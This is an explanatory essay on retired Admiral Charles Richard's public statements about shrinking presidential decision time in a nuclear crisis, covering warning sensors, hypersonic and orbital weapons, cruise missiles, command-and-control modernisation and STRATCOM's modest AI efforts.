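# Admiral Charles Richard on shrinking decision time and the speed of nuclear crises

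## Warning time and decision time in a nuclear crisis

Charles "Chas" Richard is a retired US Navy admiral who led US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces and strategic deterrence, from November 2019 to December 2022. He spent his career in submarines. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he was one of the last officers on active duty to have interviewed with Admiral Hyman Rickover for a place in the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme (*Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Vice Admiral Charles A. Richard*, 2019). Before leading STRATCOM, he had served there twice, once as deputy commander. After retiring he taught at the University of Virginia, and in March 2026 he became president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs three federally funded research centres (IDA, 2026).

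In January 2021 a reporter asked Richard about early warning of advanced threats such as hypersonic weapons. According to U.S. Strategic Command's *Interview with the Defense Writers Group* (2021), he answered that a number of things the United States does in nuclear command and control assume "a certain amount of warning". He said the country would have to take steps to keep that assumption true or else change its posture. Judging that claim requires knowing how much warning exists now and how much of it is left by the time the president has to choose.

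### What NC3 does

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, command posts, links and procedures that connect the president to the nuclear forces. Only the president can order those forces to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Richard counted a little over 204 in 2021.

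*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions the Pentagon gives this network: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing them day to day. All five are subject to what nuclear planners call the "always/never" requirement. A valid presidential order must always get through, whatever the damage, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without such an order. These demands conflict because every extra check makes a mistaken launch less likely but takes time that a genuine order might need.

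### From the first heat signal to the launch order

Infrared satellites would give the first sign of a missile attack by detecting the hot plume of a large rocket engine. Knight-Boyle (2025) writes in *All the King's Weapons* that they would pick up a launch almost instantaneously. Ground stations process the signal and send it to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace warning command in Colorado; to STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

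The next warning comes from large US radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. According to Knight-Boyle, they could detect an intercontinental missile about 10 minutes after launch, depending on the launch site. Infrared sensors detect a hot engine while radars detect a solid object, so a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that the United States requires at least two independent sensor systems to detect the threat before an alert goes out.

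Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the missile warning system in 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explained that satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch also pick up other phenomena, in the atmosphere and on the ground, with similar infrared signatures. In 1979, duty officers held 78 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 1,544 routine conferences. According to Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, warning crews have three minutes from the first satellite and radar reports to give a preliminary judgement on whether North America is under attack.

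If the threat looks real, more and more people join a conference call. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference. Only the last, the missile attack conference, included the president, and none had ever been convened by the time of their report. The present procedure is similar. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that more senior people join step by step, though the president would probably join immediately in a massive surprise attack. This first call is an emergency conference, in which advisers explain what seems to be happening. When the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, it becomes a nuclear decision conference, in which participants select an option, authenticate the order and send it.

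The STRATCOM commander, a post Richard held for three years, would probably brief the president on the options. The president may pick a prepared plan from the briefcase that a military aide carries, ask for a new one, or wait. Blair notes that a new plan could take hours or days, which would rule it out in a short crisis.

A code then confirms the president's identity within seconds, and sending the order to the launch crews takes a couple of minutes. Crews of the land-based Minuteman missiles need little more than a minute to complete their checklist. Blair estimates that all of these missiles, as many as 400, could leave their underground silos less than five minutes after the president's order. Submarines need about 15 minutes.

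### The decision-time budget

Flight time runs from launch to impact. Warning time begins later, when a sensor detects the attack, and how much later depends on both the sensors and the missile. When the Air Force completed its first missile-warning radars in 1961, a Soviet missile took somewhat less than 30 minutes to arrive. According to the National Security Archive, the radars gave about 15 minutes' warning. Infrared satellites in the 1970s detected missiles earlier in flight, which extended the warning time to cover much of the other half of the flight.

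Decision time is the part of warning time in which leaders can choose, after officers have assessed the attack and the participants have conferred, and while enough minutes remain to send and carry out an order. Richard's broader phrase, "decision space", includes the acceptable options as well as the time. A president with ten minutes to decide has more decision space if several options are acceptable than if only one is.

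As arithmetic:

decision time = flight time − detection and assessment − conferring − sending and executing the order

The Congressional Research Service gives a flight time of around 30 minutes for a long-range missile from Russian territory and perhaps half that for one from a submarine near the US coast. The last term is harder to estimate. Blair's five minutes ends when the missiles leave their silos, when they are still close to where the enemy warheads will land. In a 1975 study by RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, Minuteman missiles would reach a safer point, at high altitude, about seven minutes after the president's decision. The table uses this figure, which the National Security Archive (2019) published.

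| Interval, in minutes | Land-based missile | Submarine missile, close range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 | Congressional Research Service |
| Launch to radar detection | 10 | 2 (assumed) | Knight-Boyle; Hart and Goldwater |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 | Blair |
| Briefing the president | 0.5 | 0.5 | Blair |
| Order sent, missiles at high altitude | 7 | 7 | National Security Archive |
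| **Left for choosing (illustrative)** | **9.5** | **2.5** | |

The totals are illustrative, because much of the real system is secret and the inputs come from different decades. The table's two minutes for radar to find a submarine missile is a guess, since Hart and Goldwater say only that it would happen "within minutes". The half-minute briefing is the shortest that Blair reports. The table leaves out the time needed to find the president and connect the advisers, for which there is no good public number. That time may not be short, because Blair writes that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time.

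If officers accept the satellite report without waiting for radar, the president's decision time rises to about 19.5 minutes in the first case and 4.5 in the second. For a land-based missile, waiting for confirmation therefore takes up roughly half of the available decision time. The steps can also overlap, which leaves more time than simple subtraction suggests. Blair says STRATCOM tries to get a head start by activating the procedure before anyone has confirmed an attack, sometimes before a missile has left the ground.

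Published estimates are similar. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts give the president less than 10 minutes to decide. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis start with 30 minutes and subtract the launch process, which takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. That leaves 28 or 18 minutes for everything before launch, of which they write that the president would get at most twelve. Blair puts the figure at six minutes or less in some high-threat situations. These estimates are not fully independent, because Brown and Lewis took their twelve minutes from a commission of Global Zero, a disarmament group that Blair co-founded, and Knight-Boyle's timing for the radars also rests partly on Blair's work.

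The figures in the submarine column depend heavily on the target. If the missile is aimed at Washington rather than the silos, the order must leave the capital before impact, but the Minutemen do not have to be in the air by then. Only two minutes are needed, for transmission, instead of seven, so the president has 7.5 minutes to decide instead of 2.5.

Decision time could also be much shorter than the table suggests. A submarine can in principle fire its missile on a depressed trajectory, a lower and flatter path that shortens the flight. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, found that such flights would take about as long as the United States needs to launch its land-based missiles. Decision time would then be close to zero, even without hypersonic weapons. However, the CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged that Moscow might move a few submarines closer to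 the American coast but would probably fire their missiles on standard trajectories, with flight times well above the theoretical minimum.

Both columns also assume an attack without any preceding crisis. Speaking at the University of Alabama in Huntsville in May 2022, Richard rated the chance of such a "bolt out of the blue" as low and said he worried more about limited use of tactical nuclear weapons. In a war that had already begun, the president and the advisers might be together when the warning came, and the attack might be small enough to leave most US forces untouched.

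### Which forces the deadline binds

The decision has a deadline only because some forces might not survive to be used later. Silo-based missiles are the clearest case, since their positions are fixed and known. Bombers on the ground are vulnerable too, but in peacetime they carry no nuclear weapons. Blair says loading them would take 12 to 24 hours, so a decision made within half an hour would not get them into the air armed. Submarines on patrol, by contrast, can wait months for an order, according to Blair.

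Launch under attack means firing the silo missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. The older phrase "launch on warning" means much the same thing. The idea is nearly as old as the missiles. According to the National Security Archive, Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor and White House science adviser, pointed out in 1959 that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its own missiles before it lost them. The option entered the war plan and official policy under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Guidance from 2013, quoted by Brown and Lewis, directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it.

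Riding out an attack means absorbing the first strikes and then retaliating with the surviving forces, chiefly the submarines at sea. The president could wait to learn whether the attack was real, how large it was and who had launched it, but the United States would probably lose many silo missiles if they were the target. A president can currently take either course, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a delayed response was available even during the Cold War.

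Richard wanted to keep the land-based missiles ready for prompt use. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2019 that taking them off alert would diminish one of their main contributions, and that a race between two countries to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis would be destabilising. This argument supports having the option of prompt use but doesn't settle when a president should use it.

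Even if a president delays a reply, the submarines that survive still need an order. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy a large part of the ground-based sensors and command posts, leaving the country to depend mostly on aircraft that had taken off in time. Today those aircraft would be the E-4B, a flying command centre, and the E-6B, which can relay orders to submarines and launch Minuteman missiles by itself. At least one E-4B is always ready to take off within minutes. In the first 15 or 30 minutes, a president who means to wait urgently needs to get to safety and stay in contact with such an aircraft, or to make sure that a successor can.

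## How new weapons could shorten warning

Richard's speeches and testimony from 2021 and 2022 contain four reasons to expect less warning. In *Address to the Space and Missile Defense Symposium on China's 'Strategic Breakout'*, Richard (2021) said that hypersonic weapons use "atypical trajectory geometries" to evade detection. In May 2022 he told senators that a Chinese orbital weapon could attack from any direction. That August, in *Space and Missile Defense Imperatives*, Richard (2022) called a "garden variety" cruise missile on a quiet submarine a very underappreciated threat. Fourth, an enemy could attack the warning system itself. Richard raised cyberattacks on NC3 in the 2021 speech, and his written testimony from March 2022, *Statement of Charles A. Richard* (Richard, 2022), listed anti-satellite weapons among the risks.

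Glide vehicles and orbital weapons have drawn most of the attention. Both launch on large rockets, which infrared satellites are built to detect, so they mainly threaten the radar report that confirms an attack. Using cruise missiles or disabling a satellite could prevent the initial satellite warning.

### Glide vehicles and the radar horizon

A warhead from a long-range ballistic missile coasts through space on an arc that can rise more than 1,000 km above the ground. A hypersonic glide vehicle leaves on the same kind of rocket but soon drops back into the upper atmosphere, where it glides most of the way at an altitude of around 50 km or less. The curve of the Earth hides a low object from a ground radar for longer than a high one. If the object is at altitude *h*, it comes into view at a distance along the ground of about

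*d* = *R* · arccos(*R* / (*R* + *h*))

where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. For a glider at 50 km the ratio is 0.992, the angle is 0.125 radians and the distance is about 800 km. At 5 km per second the glider covers that in 160 seconds. For a warhead at 1,000 km the angle is 0.527 radians and the distance about 3,400 km, which takes more than 11 minutes at the same speed.

A cruise missile flies far lower still. A sensor 10 feet off the ground can detect a target at 300 feet from about 25 nautical miles (46 km) away, according to CSIS (2021), a Washington research institute. The table also includes an object in low orbit, at an illustrative altitude of 150 km.

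| Object | Altitude | Distance at which a ground radar can detect it | Speed | Time to reach the radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic warhead | 1,000 km | 3,400 km | 5 km/s | 11 minutes |
| Orbital weapon | 150 km | 1,400 km | 7.6 km/s | 3 minutes |
| Glide vehicle | 50 km | 800 km | 5 km/s | 2.7 minutes |
| Cruise missile | 300 feet | 46 km | 0.25 km/s | 3 minutes |

These figures are rounded and assume constant speed. Air bends radar beams slightly, which extends their range somewhat, but large warning radars do not scan all the way down to the horizon, which reduces it somewhat.

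The radars are also far in front of most targets. A glider that flew past the one in north-west Greenland would still be about 3,500 km from the missile silos in North Dakota, a distance that takes nearly 12 minutes to cover at 5 km per second. But a glider can turn, so an attacker could try to send it around the radar's field of view.

Suppose a glider arrived 30 minutes after launch. A radar near the target would confirm the attack less than three minutes before impact, but the Minuteman missiles need about seven minutes to reach a safer altitude. A president who insisted on radar confirmation would have no time to launch them, while one who accepted the satellite report alone would still have about 19.5 minutes, the same as with an ordinary land-based missile, because the first alarm would come just as early. The glider therefore makes it much riskier to wait for the second sensor.

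The best objection to Richard's point about glide vehicles is that the United States would likely detect the booster's launch, as it would for any ballistic missile. The Congressional Research Service (2026) makes this point, but adds that the United States could not predict the glider's path afterwards. General Glen VanHerck, who led the command responsible for defending North America, went further in March 2022. He testified that China's glider would be able to evade current early warning from both space and the ground because it approaches low and manoeuvres in mid-flight (The Washington Times, 2022). Taken literally, his claim is hard to reconcile with a launch on a large rocket, but it makes more sense if he meant tracking the glider after the rocket has burned out. Richard was more careful in 2021, when he said that the existing sensors "may not be sufficient to detect and track" these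 missiles.

Late radar detection matters more for missile defence than for the president's decision. *Report to Congress Hypersonic Missile Defense*, a Congressional Research Service paper reposted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, notes that late detection leaves a defender minimal time to launch interceptors. An interceptor needs a precise track of its target, while a president deciding whether to launch the silo missiles needs to know that the attack is real and have a rough idea of its size and where it is going.

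### How fast and how visible gliders are

Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, used a computer model to check two common claims: that gliders arrive sooner than ballistic missiles and that warning satellites cannot follow them. Cameron Tracy worked at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and David Wright at MIT. They based their glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle, and gave it a mass of 1,000 kg and 2.6 times as much lift as drag. The model calculates the flight in small time steps from six equations of motion. The equation for speed is

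d*v*/d*t* = −ρ*v*² / 2β − *g* sin γ

Here *v* is speed, ρ is air density, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and γ is the angle of the flight path above the horizontal. The ballistic coefficient β measures how well the vehicle keeps its speed against drag, and Tracy and Wright set it at 13,000 kg per square metre. The first term matters most because a glider needs air to hold it up, and that air slows it throughout the glide. A vehicle that starts gliding at 6 km per second loses half its speed over the next 6,000 km.

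Tracy and Wright compared the glider with a ballistic warhead of the same mass, launched on the same booster, the Minotaur IV. The glider began its glide 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 km downrange, at 6.1 km per second. Over intercontinental distances, it arrived later than a warhead on a depressed trajectory, and the gap grew with range. It arrived a little sooner than a warhead on the usual high arc because its path was shorter. Gliders can therefore save some time compared with the missiles that planners normally expect, but ballistic missiles could already save more by flying lower.

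Tracy and Wright calculated how hot the glider's skin would get and how much infrared light it would give off, then compared the result with the sensitivity of two generations of American warning satellites. The older satellites detected Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, which suggests that they can pick up anything brighter than about 20 kilowatts per steradian (a measure of the power sent out in a given direction). A glider that started at 6 km per second would stay above that level for 19 minutes, while it covered about three quarters of its maximum range. For the newer satellites, Tracy and Wright used a threshold of 6 kilowatts per steradian, which the glider would exceed for essentially the whole glide. Once it dimmed below that level, it could fly at most 400 km further and turn aside by at most 200 km, leaving an area about the size of Pennsylvania still under threat.

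The result on speed is firmer than the result on visibility. It depends on drag and on data from real HTV-2 flights, and the model's maximum range of 7,630 km is close to an earlier independent estimate of 7,500 km. The visibility result depends on sensors whose true performance is secret. Its 6-kilowatt threshold comes from a 2004 American Physical Society study of a hypothetical satellite, and operators may not be able to track a glider reliably from minute to minute even if it is bright enough to detect. The Washington Times (2022) reported in October that existing space and ground systems could not detect hypersonic missiles until late in flight. That conflicts with the model's result for the glide. If the claim includes the launch, it also conflicts with the Congressional Research Service.

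The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, published in 2023, suggests that missile defence is the reason to build gliders, even though they are slower than a low-flying ballistic missile. It compared the non-nuclear hypersonic missiles that the US military is developing with ballistic missiles that carry manoeuvrable warheads, and found that both could provide the speed needed for urgent strikes. The hypersonic missiles would probably be no more likely to survive unless the enemy had highly effective long-range defences, which intercept warheads in space, above the height at which gliders fly. Buying 300 hypersonic missiles and sustaining them for 20 years would cost $17.9 billion, compared with $13.4 billion for 300 of the ballistic missiles.

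The study does not deal with nuclear warning, and the missiles it examines have shorter ranges than those aimed at the United States from Russia or China. But Richard described the purpose of Russia's new weapons in similar terms, testifying in March 2022 that Russia had designed their flight-path adjustments to avoid US missile defences.

### China's test of July 2021

The second part of Richard's case concerns fractional orbital bombardment, in which a weapon enters a low orbit and comes down before completing a circuit. In his March 2022 testimony, Richard said that China first tested such a system with a glide vehicle on 27 July 2021. The weapon flew 40,000 km, about once around the world, in over 100 minutes. He called this the greatest distance and longest flight time of any land-attack weapon. An ordinary intercontinental missile's flight lasts less than a third as long.

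Any loss of warning must therefore come from the route and from gaps in sensor coverage. The missile fields of western China are about 10,000 km from those of North Dakota across the Arctic, or about 30,000 km the other way round. The long route would take a little over an hour at orbital speed and would avoid the warning radars in Greenland, Britain and Alaska. The website Legis1 cites experts who think China could use a path over the South Pole for this reason. A space-tracking radar in Florida faces south, but as the table shows, a single ground radar can see an object approaching at an altitude of 150 km for only about three minutes.

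Infrared satellites would still detect the launch about an hour before the weapon arrived, but the launch would be difficult to interpret. A rocket putting a weapon into orbit can look much like one launching a satellite, and the weapon's target may not be clear until it starts to descend. The president could therefore learn of the attack only a few minutes before the weapon arrived. Richard also said in August 2022 that such weapons make attribution difficult. This would be true only if operators lost track of the weapon or mistook it for something else, since they could otherwise trace it back to the launch site that satellites had detected.

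An attacker would also need many of these weapons to destroy the silos, and dozens of large rockets leaving at once would not look like satellite launches. A few weapons aimed at command posts or radars are a more plausible threat. In 2021 China's weapons may not have been accurate enough even for that. Stars and Stripes (2021) repeated a *Financial Times* report that the glider had missed its target by about 25 miles. Richard declined to confirm the details.

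Beijing gave a different account in October 2021, when a foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, said that China had carried out a routine test of a reusable spacecraft. The ministry said that launch took place on 16 July, 11 days before the flight Richard described, so both accounts could be true if they refer to separate launches. When Richard raised the weapon again in May 2022, the party-affiliated *Global Times* accused Washington of sensationalising a Chinese nuclear threat to justify its own expansion, according to The Washington Times.

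In that May testimony Richard said of the Chinese system, "No nation in history has ever demonstrated that capability." This is fair if he meant an orbital weapon that releases a glide vehicle, but orbital bombardment itself is much older. He acknowledged in 2021 that the technology recalled "Soviet-era concepts". The Soviet Union began testing an orbital missile in the 1960s and kept 18 of them in silos from 1969 until 1983. These missiles could have approached from the south, behind the American radars of the time. Infrared satellites that entered service in the 1970s removed much of the surprise because they could detect a launch whatever the missile's direction.

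### Cruise missiles from quiet submarines

A cruise missile may be the hardest of these weapons to detect in time, although it is the least new. It has wings and a jet engine and flies within the atmosphere, often slower than sound. A cruise missile launched from a submarine uses only a small rocket motor at launch, so it doesn't produce the large, hot plume that warning satellites detect. At low altitude it also stays below the radar horizon until it is about 46 km away. Such an attack could begin without either the satellite report or the radar report that the US procedure relies on.

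Raising the sensor gives much more warning. CSIS calculates that a sensor on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet could detect the same missile 144 nautical miles away, and one on an aircraft at 60,000 feet could detect it at 323. At 0.25 km per second, the missile would take about 18 and 40 minutes to cover those distances, compared with three minutes for the sensor near the ground. But each balloon or aircraft covers only its own stretch of coast, and the United States would have to keep enough of them in the air all the time.

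The missile's slow speed makes it hard to notice but also limits what it can do. The nearest Minuteman silos, in Montana, are roughly 900 km from the Pacific, about an hour's flight. To destroy 400 silos, an attacker would need hundreds of missiles, all flying undetected over American territory for an hour or more. Washington is a much easier target because it lies close to the Atlantic, and a few missiles could kill the president or cut off the capital before any conference had begun. Richard's warning is strongest for that kind of attack, which threatens the president more than the nuclear weapons.

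### Attacks on the warning system

In 2021 Richard called Russian and Chinese cyber activity a threat to NC3 and said the network must be able to keep working through advanced attacks. His prepared speech gave no example of a cyberattack that had disrupted missile warning. The evidence on anti-satellite weapons is more concrete, though much of it comes from General James Dickinson, then head of US Space Command. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Strategic Command* (2022), he cited Chinese tests of two anti-satellite missiles and a Russian test that destroyed a satellite in November 2021. He also said a Chinese satellite, the SJ-21, had docked with a defunct satellite and moved it to a different orbit.

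The SJ-21 is more relevant to missile warning than the Russian missile test because it worked at roughly the same height as the main American warning satellites, which orbit about 36,000 km up. The Russian missile hit a satellite only a few hundred kilometres above the Earth. China describes the SJ-21 as a craft for clearing space debris.

But Richard also told a House hearing on 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, that US nuclear command and control was in its "most defended, most resilient lineup" ever. The remark appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2023 Strategic Forces Posture* (2023). He was reassuring Congress during a crisis and kept his reasons for the closed session, so outsiders can't check the claim. It is consistent with his warnings, because a system can be stronger than before and still face a growing threat.

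The possibility of attacks on warning satellites makes the other new weapons more dangerous. If radar can detect gliders and orbital weapons only in the last few minutes before impact, early warning depends on infrared satellites alone. Disabling those satellites would then help an enemy more than it would have when radar could still detect ballistic warheads 10 minutes after launch. But an unexplained loss of several warning satellites would itself put American commanders on alert.

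### Tracking satellites in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's main answer is to put many more infrared satellites in low orbits, where they can follow a glider after its booster burns out. In October 2022, the Pentagon was planning a network of 550 satellites in seven layers, one of them for tracking, according to The Washington Times. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles' Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable* reported in December 2023 that the Space Development Agency, which buys these satellites for the Pentagon, had approved L3Harris's plans to build 16 of them.

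At the end of 2025 the tracking layer was still at the prototype stage. The Space Development Agency had launched eight demonstration satellites in 2023 and 2024, and the Missile Defense Agency had launched two of its own. The Space Development Agency launched its first 42 operational satellites in September and October 2025, but these relay data and do not track missiles. It planned to begin launching operational tracking satellites in 2026. In December 2025 it ordered 72 more tracking satellites, to be launched starting in fiscal year 2029.

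A few prototypes are not enough because each satellite sees only a small part of the Earth. By the horizon formula, a satellite 1,000 km up can see the ground out to about 3,400 km in every direction, or roughly 7 percent of the Earth's surface. Because it moves, any one place stays in its view for less than 18 minutes. Ten such satellites leave gaps, and two must usually observe a glider at the same time to fix its position accurately. Larger numbers would also make the network harder to destroy. At the House hearing, Dickinson argued for resilience through many satellites "as opposed to just a few", although low orbits are the ones that anti-satellite missiles have already reached.

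Axios' *U.S. trails China and Russia on hypersonic weapons, task force finds* (2025) reported that a group of former defence officials had called fast, manoeuvrable weapons "a paradigm shift in modern warfare". The group also concluded that shooting missiles down after launch would not be enough. Its report appeared as the Trump administration was starting work on Golden Dome, a planned $175 billion missile shield.

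A complete layer of tracking satellites would show where a glider was and which targets it could still reach, many minutes before a ground radar could. The glider's path would still be unpredictable, because the glider can turn at any time. And because the tracking satellites detect heat, as the launch-warning satellites do, they would not provide the independent check that radar now provides.

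## What Richard proposed: better warning, modern command and control, and changed posture

Richard's January 2021 remark about assuming "a certain amount of warning" implied that the United States had two options, to preserve that warning or to change its posture, meaning where it keeps its nuclear forces and how ready they are. He was answering a question about a U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) study of how to detect and assess attacks by hypersonic and other advanced weapons. According to STRATCOM, he said the study would contribute to a new design for missile warning and missile defence, alongside work by Space Command, the Space Force and the Missile Defense Agency.

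Over the next 19 months he said more about both courses. He also pressed Congress to pay for new NC3 equipment, though mostly for reasons that had little to do with warning time.

### Earlier and faster warning

In written testimony from April 2021, Richard told senators that ground radars alone could not cope with future missiles, partly because of geography. STRATCOM was therefore "focused on increasing decision space" through a network that could correlate data from any sensor, which means working out which reports refer to the same object. If a satellite loses a glider as it cools, and a ship's radar then detects a fast object a thousand kilometres further on, officers need to know whether there is one weapon or two. With future satellites, Richard wrote, such a network "may be able to" follow gliders, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles throughout their flight. It would also select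 the best-placed weapon to respond, so he had missile defence in mind as well as the president's decision.

The earlier estimates of decision time were 9.5 minutes for a land-based missile and 2.5 minutes for a submarine-launched missile fired from close range. These figures roughly cap how much each improvement could add.

| Improvement | Step it shortens | Most it could add, land-based missile | Most it could add, submarine missile |
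|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the attack from space without waiting for radar | Detection | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Correlating sensor data instantly | Assessment | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Transmitting the order instantly | Sending | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

Earlier detection would help a lot against land-based missiles and even more against a glider, which a radar near the target might not detect until the last three minutes. But the president would lose the independent check that radar provides.

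Warning time would increase most for cruise missiles. A sensor near the ground gives about three minutes' warning, less than the 5.5 minutes needed to assess the attack, brief the president and send an order out of Washington. A sensor on a balloon at 10,000 feet would give 18 minutes, leaving the president 12.5 minutes to decide.

Faster correlation can save at most the three minutes that warning crews now have for their preliminary judgement, and it would save all three only if nobody checked the result. Saving two minutes would still matter in a submarine attack, because it would raise the president's time from 2.5 minutes to 4.5. Correlation could help more by allowing earlier detection, if it let officers confirm a glider's track before a radar near the target detected it.

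In his April 2021 testimony, Richard also asked for better low-frequency radio links to the forces (last row of the table), with longer range, greater protection and "more rapid transmission times". Better links could shorten only the time spent sending the order, which is about two of the seven minutes allowed for getting Minuteman missiles to a safer altitude. The launch crews' checklist and the missiles' climb take up the rest.

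### Compensating by posture

In August 2022 Richard told a missile defence conference in Alabama that the United States needed either to get early warning or to conclude that it would not and "reposture to account for that". He reminded the audience of a time when "we had no warning at all and we compensated by posture".

He had made the point more fully a year earlier in *A Conversation with Admiral Richard*, when Rebeccah Heinrichs, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, asked him about missile defence. He said a country can keep a more relaxed posture when it has more warning, and has to make up for shorter warning in how it deploys its forces. His example was the way the United States had once deployed the bases of Strategic Air Command, which controlled its bombers during the Cold War, though he said he wasn't proposing to do that again.

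The August 2022 speech listed dispersal, hardening, redundancy and mobility. These measures make warning time less important, whereas better sensors lengthen it. A president who knows that enough weapons and command posts will survive doesn't have to send an order before the warheads land, so the seven minutes needed to launch the Minutemen no longer cut into the time to decide.

Richard also said that limiting the damage from attacks would give leaders "more decision space". Limiting damage would make waiting more acceptable but wouldn't add any minutes either, so he seems to be using the phrase broadly here, as he does elsewhere.

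Only the bombers and command posts can benefit from a changed posture, because the Minuteman silos cannot move and the submarines on patrol are already hidden. In *The Future of Strategic Deterrence and Nuclear Modernization* (2021), the Brookings Institution's transcript of a May 2021 event, Richard said that putting the bombers back on alert would take time and a presidential order.

Richard said in August 2022 that the crews of STRATCOM's Looking Glass aircraft, which serve as a flying command post, had carried out extended periods of continuous airborne operations in response to the war in Ukraine. STRATCOM had also introduced graded alert conditions for hardening NC3. In January 2021, however, Richard had said that a future command post might or might not be in the air, as long as it could survive.

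Changing posture can raise the conflict between "always" and "never" again, because forces that are readier to survive an attack can also be more exposed to accidents. Strategic Air Command kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock for much of the 1960s, and stopped in 1968 after B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain and Greenland.

"No president ever has to make a time-urgent decision," Richard said at Brookings, adding that he was not allowed to write a plan that required one. He still wanted a president to be able to decide quickly, because an opponent who knows the president can do so will think differently about attacking. On this account, shorter warning could take away the option of launching the silo missiles in time, and some of their deterrent value with it. But it does not force a president to hurry, because the submarines can still retaliate later.

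### NC3 Next Generation

STRATCOM calls the modernisation of nuclear command and control NC3 Next Generation. Richard told the defence writers in January 2021 that "it's not a thing". He contrasted it with a new Columbia-class submarine, which will appear at the pier one day and which the Navy will then operate for 42 years. The command and control network has more than 200 systems and will not arrive all at once, because the armed services replace its parts at different times. STRATCOM therefore planned the work as a series of numbered increments, each building on the last.

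Increment 1 consisted of programmes that already had funding. Richard's April 2021 testimony gave it four aims:

- a stronger position in space
- better protection against attacks on computers and codes
- less dependence on old systems that the services could no longer maintain
- a network that operators could reconfigure as conditions changed

The NC3 Enterprise Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 under the STRATCOM commander, oversees the whole NC3 system. It sets requirements and engineering standards but buys nothing itself. Its director, Rear Admiral Ronald Fritzemeier, compared it to an orchestra conductor.

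Richard testified in March 2022 that the first new satellite terminals were in the field and that the services had begun to replace outdated encryption devices. The Air Force was moving the data links of an old message system off telephone-era technology. A trial of digital high-frequency radio had passed its first step. In 2020 he had called this kind of radio a fairly cheap backup that depended less on other infrastructure.

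Richard's main argument for modernizing command and control was the age of the existing systems. He wrote in March 2022 that maintenance problems "increasingly compromise the reliability" of the older ones. At Brookings he said that engineers had designed parts of the network before the internet existed, and that protecting them was like fitting a modern engine computer to a 1973 Chevelle: "There's just nothing to hook it to."

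Cyber defence came next, although Richard always added that he had confidence in the existing network. When a reporter asked in January 2021 about the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence had entered many US government networks, he said he had seen no sign of compromise in NC3. STRATCOM had taken a few precautions on "a handful of systems". He credited the network's diversity and relative isolation.

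Speed is a small part of Richard's written case. In the NC3 section of his April 2021 testimony, only the request for faster radio transmission concerns sending an order sooner. The phrase "increasing decision space" appears in a separate section on missile warning. In the NC3 section of his March 2022 testimony, "more rapidly" refers to developing and delivering equipment.

New terminals and codes do little for a president who has to decide before impact. They help more if the president intends to wait, because an order given after the attack can get through only if the communication links survive. In this respect, NC3 modernisation is more like changing posture than improving warning.

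Richard also recognized the danger of haste, at least in China's case. In April 2021 he wrote that China seemed to have moved part of its force to launch on warning. He found this "particularly unsettling" because its forces were inexperienced and would have little time to assess an attack and decide how to respond, which made error more likely. American crews have far more practice, but they would face a similar shortage of time.

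### What Richard said about AI

Richard said little about AI in these years. In his April 2021 testimony, he described an NC3 strategy with four lines of effort. The fourth was to make more use of "critical technology enablers", including AI, digital engineering and computer simulation. He did not say which NC3 tasks AI would perform.

In March 2022 he reported that STRATCOM had set up a Command Data and AI Center to work on "the command's most intractable problems". The command was following guidance from the deputy secretary of defence and recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created. He did not name the problems or say that the centre would handle missile warning or launch orders.

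According to the same passage, STRATCOM had completed a 90-day pilot project "in an effort to 'go faster.'" The pilot looked at whether commercial companies and unclassified data from unusual sources could help with the command's harder problems. It had nothing to do with launch decisions, though the phrase "go faster" is easy to misread that way.

Richard often said "go faster", usually about the Pentagon's slow procurement. In U.S. Strategic Command's *Interview with Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies Web Series* (2020), he gave that answer when asked how industry could help. He said it again in August 2022, citing as an example the Hound Dog, a 1950s nuclear cruise missile that went from Air Force requirement to first delivery in 31 months.

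Richard came closest to connecting AI with time during questions after the August 2022 speech. He said AI work at STRATCOM and Space Command was giving "a much better understanding of what the opponent is doing", which gave "a wider window to influence it" and to show the opponent that negotiation was the least bad option. This window comes before any missile launch, so it is separate from the minutes between launch and impact. Days of warning that a rival is preparing to attack may be more useful than any time saved in a control room. Richard said he could not go into detail, so it is impossible to judge how well the tools worked.

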